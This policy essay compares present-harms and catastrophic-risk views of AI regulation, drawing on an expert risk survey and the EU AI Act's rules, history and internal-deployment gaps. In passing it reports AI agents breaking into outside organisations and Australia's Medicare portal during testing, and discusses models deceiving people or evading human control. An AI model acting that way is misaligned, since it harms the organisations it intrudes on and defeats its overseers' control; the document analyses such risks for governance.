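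They also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. Simple multiplication gives a 1% guess the same weight as a 1% rate measured over many years. Some people would discount the guess, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* accordingly separates observable risks from speculative ones and ranks risks by evidence and tractability. Others would give the worst outcomes extra weight because nobody can rule them out. Both camps can appeal to this kind of caution. *Regulating AI* criticises state committees for reducing algorithmic bias to a matter of model risk assessments, then discusses a version of the precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on those who promote a technology.

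Fairness to those already harmed can justify giving present harms more weight than a count of losses would. A tenant rejected by biased software may already be poor, so losing the flat does more damage than it would to a wealthier person. Some people would object to weighing the tenant's loss against other harms at all, because they believe the state owes everyone equal treatment whatever else it has to do. The agency could respect that view by reserving a minimum number of staff for discrimination cases. In the example, reserving 30 people for the second risk and leaving 70 for the first would still give the first camp 97% of its best result.

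Longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, give extra weight to extinction risks because they count the generations that extinction would prevent from being born. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many of them consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century. If the main arguments for that risk fail, immediate harms from AI become relatively more important, but so do poverty, global health and climate change. Rejecting those arguments is therefore not enough to show that the money should go to auditing software.

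The catastrophic-risk camp can make its case without counting future people. A one-in-1,000 chance of human extinction amounts to about 8 million expected deaths among people now alive, which would be enough to give the risk very large weight.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accepts that trade-offs are unavoidable because governments have limited resources and the public has limited attention. It sorts situations by their potential consequences and their urgency, rather than reducing everything to a single number. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads, and how much time is left to intervene. Where urgency is high and the consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse, the paper recommends assessing risks before a system's release and preparing to intervene afterwards. This is a reasonable way to organise an agency's work, but it wouldn't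 settle the dispute. The present-harms camp can call its problem urgent because people are already suffering, and the catastrophic-risk camp can do the same because the time to act may be running out.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is the most systematic recent attempt to compare these risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

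The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would continue their existing practices, and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations", or cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

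These five risks had the highest average severity if existing practices continue:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
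| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Discrimination was not among the top five, although 100 of the experts said it was an area they knew about. The experts still put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% with pragmatic mitigations. Their estimate for AI that pursues its own goals, the risk closest to the takeover Christiano fears, was in the same range at 9%, down from about 17% without the mitigations.

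These figures partly support the catastrophic-risk camp. A regime that never examined frontier models would miss much of what the experts considered most dangerous, including weapons development and AI systems that deceive people. Saeri and colleagues add that for some of these risks, downstream businesses and users would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harm.

But the top five include more than that camp's worries. False information is already a problem, and neither bias audits nor weapons tests would do much about the centralisation of power. Five risks remained above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations, including environmental harm as well as inequality and unemployment. To address the persistent risks that come from market structure, Saeri and colleagues point to competition policy and labour protections. A government could therefore adopt each camp's preferred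 rules and still be accused of neglecting some risks.

Using the average severity scores as weights in the staffing example would be a mistake. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that each score is an average of the levels 1 to 5, weighted by the probability of each level. The step from level 3 to level 4 therefore counts the same as any other. But in deaths, level 3 means 1 to 99, level 4 means up to a million, and level 5 means more than a million. A risk certain to cause level 3 harm scores 3, and so does one with equal chances of negligible (level 1) and catastrophic (level 5) harm, although the first would kill fewer than 100 people and the second more than 500,000 on average.

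An average score can hide whether an expert sees any chance of catastrophe. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of causing substantial harm (level 3), a 30% chance of severe harm (level 4) and no chance of catastrophe. These ratings average 3.3, not far below the scores in the table. The expert's reason for them was that biased systems for hiring, credit, health care and criminal justice were spreading without adequate safeguards and could shut whole groups out of economic opportunities.

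The word "catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. According to MIT FutureTech, the top level for unequal treatment was "systemic oppression at global scale". Experts were supposed to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a financial loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The scale also put a million deaths and human extinction on the same level, so the results don't reflect any special weight a reader might give to extinction.

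These probabilities may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to volunteer. They also rated the areas they worked on, where their concern may have been greatest. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts making long-range forecasts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but their threshold for catastrophe was 800 million deaths instead of one million. Adding up the percentages would not give the total chance of disaster, because the risks overlap.

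When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, only 26.8% chose the most common answer, cyberattacks and weapons, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, which came second. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity. The experts may have cared about something that the severity scale did not capture, or the risk may have been more familiar to people outside the field.

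Assessing a charge of disproportion would ideally require figures on how much harm each additional effort prevents, and the survey offers only a hint. In the experts' estimates, pragmatic mitigations lowered the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for the AI race, which might mean that these risks are easier to reduce. But the estimates for both risks started high, so they had further to fall, and the experts may have imagined different mitigations. The survey did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost. In the next phase, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers will study public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether their responses are proportionate to the experts' concern.

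## How the EU AI Act sorts AI by use and by model

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test of both charges because it combines use-based rules with frontier rules. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. As the European Parliament's research service explains in *AI Act* (2025), the law treats AI systems according to the risk they pose and general-purpose AI models according to what they can do.

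A model is the trained component, and a system is the product that someone uses. The same model may be part of a chatbot, a coding tool and a program that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the full text of the amended Act, including these definitions, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). To count as an AI system under the Act, a system must infer from its inputs how to produce an output, so a scoring formula written entirely by hand may fall outside the law, even if its results are unfair.

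The Act also has some large exemptions. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a flawed program in a nuclear strike system. It also exempts AI built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. This last exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may matter for frontier developers. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

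### Four tiers for AI systems

The top tier consists of practices that Article 5 bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. They cover:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases
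- recognising emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- identifying people remotely and in real time for law enforcement in public places.

The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, applies the ban to more than apps designed to undress people. A provider may not sell a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the generator lacks reasonable safeguards against them. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. A use-based rule can therefore require changes to the design of a general-purpose product.

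Most of the Act's duties concern the second tier, high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can qualify as high-risk by either of two routes. The product route applies to AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside assessment of that product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. Under the 2026 amendments, software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendments also exempted AI in machinery from the Act's main requirements. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

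The other route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. It includes scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who can get a loan, and identifying people remotely from biometric data. These are the uses the present-harms camp most often wants regulated.

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of draft guidance, applies this test to recruitment. It exempts software that schedules interviews or files CVs in a searchable database, but not software that scores and ranks candidates, because the rankings are a primary input to recruiters' decisions even if recruiters can override them. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that human involvement alone does not change a system's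 classification. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it has to document its reasoning, register the system and show the assessment to national authorities on request.

Article 50 creates a third tier, made up of transparency duties that took effect in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, deepfakes must carry labels, and AI-generated content must contain marks that a machine can detect. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. These duties apply on top of the others, so a high-risk system that talks to people must meet both sets.

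All other AI systems, such as spam filters, belong to the lowest tier and face almost no requirements. Their providers and professional users must still help their staff understand AI, but since the 2026 amendments they have not had to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### What a high-risk system requires

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require the provider of a high-risk system to:

- identify and manage the system's risks
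- use data that meets quality criteria, and check it for bias
- write technical documentation
- make the system keep automatic logs
- give deployers clear instructions and information
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements, before selling it. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark found on many products sold in Europe, and registers the system. If the system later turns out not to comply, the provider must correct it.

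The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for the deployer. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it, and keep logs for at least six months. If the system appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

According to the amending regulation, the high-risk requirements are meant to address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. But they apply only to systems with a use listed in Annex III or a safety role in a regulated product, and the provider has to show only that the system is fit for that use or role. After a postponement in 2026, the requirements will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

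### The chapter on general-purpose models

Chapter V, which the Council and the Parliament added to the Commission's original proposal, applies to general-purpose AI models regardless of how they are used. *Article 53* requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

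Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A chip performing a thousand trillion of these steps per second would need about 317 years to reach that total, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

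The figure is one answer to Margaret Mitchell's objection to the 2023 pause letter, that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". Computing power is easy to count but measures danger imperfectly, because more efficient training can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or designate a model below it. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the criteria for designation, which include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it. A provider whose model meets the high-impact test must notify the Commission, and a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to reconsider.

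Article 55 adds four duties for these models, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out in a chart. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- monitor, report and deal with serious incidents
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

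Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, or demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The reporting duty covers serious incidents, which the Act defines to include even a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If an AI agent broke into a European health insurer's records, as one did with Australia's Medicare portal, the break-in could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

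### What counts as a systemic risk

The scope of the Article 55 duties depends heavily on the definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model into the many products that companies build on it.

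The definition's list of harms includes fundamental rights and covers actual as well as foreseeable effects, so it does not exclude discrimination or other present harms. The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is much narrower. Expert help with designing a virus fits this requirement well, since weaker models cannot provide it. Bias fits less well because crude models are often biased too, so a developer could argue that it has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. A critic could reply that only a very capable model would be adopted by thousands of employers at once, which would spread the same bias across a whole labour market. The wording allows both readings, and much of the argument about whether frontier rules protect people from present harms depends on which one regulators adopt.

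### A frontier model inside a CV-screening product

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model with more than 10^25 operations, an independent vendor builds it into a program that ranks job applications, and a private employer in the EU uses the program to choose whom to interview. Under the Act, each company has its own duties.

| Company | Main duties | Harm addressed | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
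| Developer | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Large-scale harm, such as help with weapons | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Developer | Explain the model's capabilities and limits to the vendor | Hidden flaws that pass into the vendor's product | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Vendor | Check for bias and errors, document the program, keep records, make human oversight possible | Discrimination and arbitrary rankings | December 2027 |
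| Employer | Oversee the program, monitor it, keep logs, inform staff and applicants | Secret or unchecked automated decisions | December 2027 |

The vendor itself has to test the program for bias, using realistic applications. To find out whether the program treats ethnic groups differently, the vendor may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The Act allows the vendor to process such data for this purpose if no other data would suffice, but requires it to keep the data secure and delete them after correcting the bias.

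The vendor cannot do all this alone, because some flaws may come from the model. The model's developer owes the vendor information under Article 53, and the two companies must also agree in writing on what technical access and other help the vendor will get. The 2026 amendments keep this duty for developers of open-source general-purpose AI models, although other open-source suppliers are exempt. If the vendor fine-tunes the model on old job applications, it does not normally take on the developer's duties, because companies that modify a model become subject to them only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

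The vendor of the ranking program checks its own compliance, because among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an independent assessment. An authority can examine the vendor's documents later, but by then the program may already have rejected thousands of people.

The employer must tell workers' representatives and affected employees about the program before using it at work, and must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their case. If the employer controls the program's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. It does not have to assess the program's effects on fundamental rights. As Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, that duty falls on public authorities and on deployers in areas such as credit and insurance.

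The employer's position changes if it adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank the applications instead of using a vendor's system. Taylor Wessing notes that a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a term would be responsible for a system it could not properly inspect.

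Timing creates another gap. If the vendor lawfully launches its program before the December 2027 start date, it can generally keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so many programs may lose this exemption quickly, but a vendor would have some reason to delay a major redesign.

### Who enforces each part

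Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, including those that would apply to the independent vendor and the employer. The Commission would therefore supervise the model behind the CV-screening product, and a national authority would supervise its use in hiring.

The 2026 amendments also give the AI Office some power over systems. If the frontier developer, or another company in the same corporate group, sold the ranking program, the AI Office would normally supervise both the program and the model. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. An employer outside the developer's group would still answer to national authorities. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system that it alone supervises, it must tell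 them within four months whether it will and, if not, why.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its full powers over model providers. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), these powers allow it to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

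The AI Office has grown, but it is still small for this task. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, put its staff at about 85, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), he called for more than 200 people on that work within a year. In the months before August 2026, the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer cited by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Fortune reported at the end of July that the office was adding another 38 people. If none of them were in the earlier count, the total would reach about 180.

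Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the office is significantly under-resourced. It cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030, about four times the size reported for the safety unit in 2026. These figures do not show whether rules on uses or rules on models get more staff overall, because they leave out the national authorities that will do most of the work of overseeing AI in hiring, credit and other listed uses. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because some countries were late in setting up those authorities.

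The Act addresses each camp's main concern at least in part. It still has narrower gaps. For example, a companion chatbot must disclose that it is AI and must not manipulate its users, but companionship is not a listed high-risk use. The two charges, however, are mostly about the Act's balance and execution. The catastrophic-risk camp can question whether a safety unit of this size can supervise the world's most capable models. The present-harms camp can point out that the developer in the CV-screening example already faces fines, while job applicants must wait until December 2027 for the protections written for them.

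## The charge that rules about bias and everyday uses miss frontier risk

The catastrophic-risk camp's charge fits the AI Act as the European Commission first proposed it, in April 2021, better than it fits the law now in force. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It set requirements for a program that ranks job applications, but none specifically for the developer of the frontier model underneath. In full, the argument against such a law has four steps:

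1. The gravest risks from AI come from what a model can do.
2. Use-based rules apply only when someone puts a system to a listed use.
3. A government could therefore enforce these rules perfectly and leave the gravest risks ungoverned.
4. Passing and enforcing them also uses up political will that frontier rules need.

Without the fourth step, this is a charge of omission. With it, the charge becomes one of displacement and needs much more evidence.

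### Who holds which part

Few people defend all four steps. The Future of Life Institute was arguing for the first two before ChatGPT existed. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI by default, because software spreads to new areas much faster than the EU can adopt new laws. Its examples were mostly present harms, such as anti-Muslim bias and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that had encouraged suicide. The emphasis changed after the pause letter. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) cited AI pioneers' warnings about the safety threat from advanced systems as a further reason for a strong AI Act.

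Perrigo (2023) reported in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* that Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, criticised the Act's basic design. The EU had built the law around risk categories for different uses, which Toner saw as a problem because large language models have no inherent use.

In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, the American policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) attacked bills against algorithmic discrimination that a dozen states were considering. He traced the bills to the years before ChatGPT, when discrimination dominated AI policy, but he objected mainly to their cost. They would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI was a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar services. Using an estimate made for the AI Act, Ball suggested that compliance would add 5% to 15% to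 a company's spending on AI, or 17% at worst.

Ball doubted that the benefits were worth this much, because a Washington Post survey of police departments had found only eight false arrests caused by flawed facial recognition, and because civil rights law already prohibits discrimination. The arrest count is weak evidence, since false arrests are unusually visible. A job applicant rejected by software, for example, rarely finds out why.

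Ball also expected the bills to burden frontier models. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Ball wrote that developers modify these models almost monthly, so companies would have to update their compliance documents constantly. In *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, Ball called this approach one of the worst on offer, but said the criticism was not aimed at bills like SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on frontier models. On this view, use-based rules do cover the most capable models but require the wrong work from their developers.

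Raposo (2026) makes a similar complaint about Europe in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, and thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who object to this burden may want fewer use-based rules without wanting frontier rules in their place, so the catastrophic-risk camp can't be sure of their support.

### Why a general-purpose model has no single purpose

A use-based rule depends on knowing what a product is for. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose determines whether the system is high-risk and what the provider should test. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of software that looks for signs of skin cancer in images. The developer can collect pictures from patients of different ages and skin colours and count the software's mistakes.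 Software that finds potholes needs different pictures and tests.

A general-purpose model might do both jobs and thousands of others. The institute noted that a single language model can be the foundation for several hundred products, which its developer can't list in advance. The developer may not know everything the model can do. GPT-3, for example, was trained to process ordinary language but unexpectedly could also write simple programs. For this reason, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, find it difficult to fit such AI into any of the Act's risk tiers. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare the attempt to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

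Google drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In a document sent to EU commissioners' offices in 2022, it argued that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves. This argument is hard to answer under a law that recognises only risks tied to a purpose, which is the problem Toner identified.

Legislators can add uses to the list, but only those they have thought of. A rule about one use can also change a model's design, as the EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images does. A legislature could similarly ban the sale of any model that foreseeably helps people make biological weapons and lacks reasonable safeguards. Such a rule would name a use, but it would depend on what the model can do, so in practice it would work much like a frontier rule.

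An early draft of a Texas law shows the limits of regulating models through one kind of harm. As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, California's SB 1047 would have required developers whose models cost over $100 million to take reasonable care to prevent harms above $500 million. The Texas draft instead required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it applied this duty to developers, distributors and larger corporate users of models of any size or cost. The duty would have covered far more companies, but it would not have required any of them to check whether a model could help someone design a virus.

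The second step therefore holds for ordinary use-based rules, such as those on hiring and credit, but not for every rule that mentions a use.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The first attempt to deal with general-purpose AI in the Act was to exempt it. In late 2021 Slovenia proposed a new Article 52a while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. General-purpose systems would fall outside the law unless somebody gave one a purpose the law covered. Whoever did so would become its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

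People worried about catastrophic risk disagreed about this text. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant leaned towards the exemption because no regulation was better than inappropriate regulation and would still allow good rules later. Another warned that companies would avoid assessments for the systems that most needed them.

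France took over the presidency in 2022, and Agence Europe reported that governments discussed its compromise text on 17 May. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers of general-purpose systems to meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible, assess foreseeable misuse, and undergo an outside assessment before release. It drew on the work of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI. ALLAI's *General Purpose AI & Foundation Models* argues against excluding general-purpose systems because of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI had also warned that an exemption would leave small European companies responsible for systems they could not inspect or repair.

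Large AI companies resisted. In a 2022 industry letter, Microsoft and its co-signatories saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI, because developers could not guess everything that customers would build. OpenAI told EU officials in a September 2022 paper, quoted in Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*, that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself". Perrigo (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI was publicly calling for stronger guardrails.

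ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. By then the Council had moved from exempting general-purpose systems to writing a separate article, 4b, for those that might become part of high-risk systems, but it left the Commission to adjust the requirements later.

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru, who had criticised the pause letter weeks earlier, was among the researchers who led the brief, and more than 50 organisations and individuals signed it. They argued that companies further down the supply chain cannot effectively reduce a model's risks, because the original developer chooses the data and design. They wanted regulation throughout the product cycle and opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

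So a leading present-harms organisation accepted the second step of the charge and used it to protect people from present harms. Its proposal covered all general-purpose AI, whereas a frontier rule would cover only the most capable models. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, which supported the brief, wanted rules both for AI in fields such as health care and banking and for models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) went further and called for outside assessment of models before release, and for developers to have to prove that their models were safe.

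The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, with a new Article 28b that set requirements for foundation models (roughly, the large models on which other companies build) even before they became part of any product. In November, negotiations nearly broke down over these requirements. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), Germany, France and Italy suddenly reversed their positions under pressure from national AI companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting on 9 November two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

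The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, Rinke reports in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. They argued that the Act regulated the application of AI rather than the technology, and that the risks lay in the application. The Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that "controls begin upstream, not downstream" and that exempting foundation models would be "a dangerous misstep".

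The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 28 November, set out the compromise. It merged the two institutions' articles into a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to Gstrein and colleagues.

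The final law differs from the November draft in ways that matter to both camps. The draft set the computing threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the final figure, so fewer models would have exceeded it. Its definition of systemic risk mentioned national security and public health but not fundamental rights, which the final law added. But the draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, while the final law requires adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk.

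This history supports the charge of omission against the 2021 proposal, but it does not support blaming the present-harms camp. Parts of that camp campaigned to close the gap, while companies and three national governments opposed this. The use-based design did help the opponents, because they could present a chapter on models as a departure from the law's basic approach, as the three governments did.

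### Whether the danger lies in the model or its use

The three governments are partly right that the risk lies in the application, because AI usually harms people through the way it is used. A model that could help design a virus kills nobody until someone asks for that help and acts on it.

However, use-based rules rely on users whom inspectors can find and who have reasons to comply. That describes an employer or a bank, but not someone building a weapon. Adding weapons to the list of high-risk uses would therefore achieve little unless the law also placed requirements on the developer, who can test the model and add safeguards before release. The AI Now brief made the same point about bias.

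Rules about uses fit loss of control even less well, because the harmful act may not be a use that anyone chose. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, the problem was what the agent did on its own, and a rule that takes effect only when someone declares a harmful purpose would never apply to such a case.

The first step is still too strong. The experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues rated the race between developers and the centralisation of power about as severe as dangerous capabilities, and testing a single model would reveal little about either. A weaker version is easier to defend, namely that some of the most severe risks come from what a model can do, and that its developer is often the only party able to reduce them in time. This version is enough to support the third step.

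### Models that never leave the company

Some models do consequential work before anyone outside the company can use them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Pistillo (2025) gives both examples in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

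Internal versions can also be more dangerous than the public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Staff may let such a model change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A model helping to build its successor might evade human control with no product, customer or listed use involved.

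It is unclear how far the AI Act covers this situation. The Act applies to companies that place an AI system on the market or put it into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use" in the EU. If an AI company used an unreleased model to rank applicants for jobs at its Dublin office, the hiring rules would probably apply once they take effect. But using the same model to run experiments for the next generation of models is not a listed high-risk use.

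The chapter on general-purpose models might still apply, but the Act's scope provision mentions models only when a company places them on the market. Pistillo explains how a model used for research could meet this condition. The model needs tools, permissions and other software before it can do much research, so the company has to build it into a system. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory passages, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

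Under an exception in the same recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others, provided that it doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its experiments are purely internal, and a regulator could reply that the next product depends on them. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties, which leaves more room for dispute.

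Kwon and Casper think the Act's exemption for scientific research covers tools such as models built for safety experiments, but not AI that speeds up commercial development. It is also uncertain whether the Act applies because many developers do most of their work outside the EU. Pistillo suggests that it could still apply if staff in Europe used the internal system's output, but considers the whole question open.

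Even if the Act applies to models used only internally, regulators may learn little about them. Under the code of practice, developers must submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities when they place it on the market. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

Frontier rules in the United States have similar gaps. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. But some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" inside the organisation, and neither law defines that word. The summaries also need not include the underlying test results. A federal bill introduced the same year would have required developers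 to hand over code and model weights on request, but its ban on deploying a system without complying would have applied only once the system left the developer's custody.

Internal use therefore strengthens the third step of the charge, but it also weakens the claim that frontier rules catch the danger that use-based rules miss. Catching it would require rules that apply during development and let regulators check what companies tell them.

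### Whether use-based rules exhaust political will

Political will is hard to measure, so the evidence for the fourth step is indirect. Work on use-based rules does take time. Ball describes a Colorado task force that met for most of a year without agreeing on central terms of the state's discrimination law. In Europe, the Commission asked standards bodies in May 2023 to write technical standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's research service, the bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by late October 2026 they had published one standard and the Commission had still not requested any for general-purpose models.

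Neither example shows that work on bias and everyday uses displaced work on frontier risk. Nobody has shown that Colorado's task force would otherwise have worked on frontier models, and the Commission points model developers to its code of practice rather than to standards.

Recent American lawmaking also makes it seem unlikely that political will is in small, fixed supply. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 that became law. The bills dealt with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. We can't tell from these totals what legislators would have done about frontier models if they had ignored bias, but they took up both in the same year.

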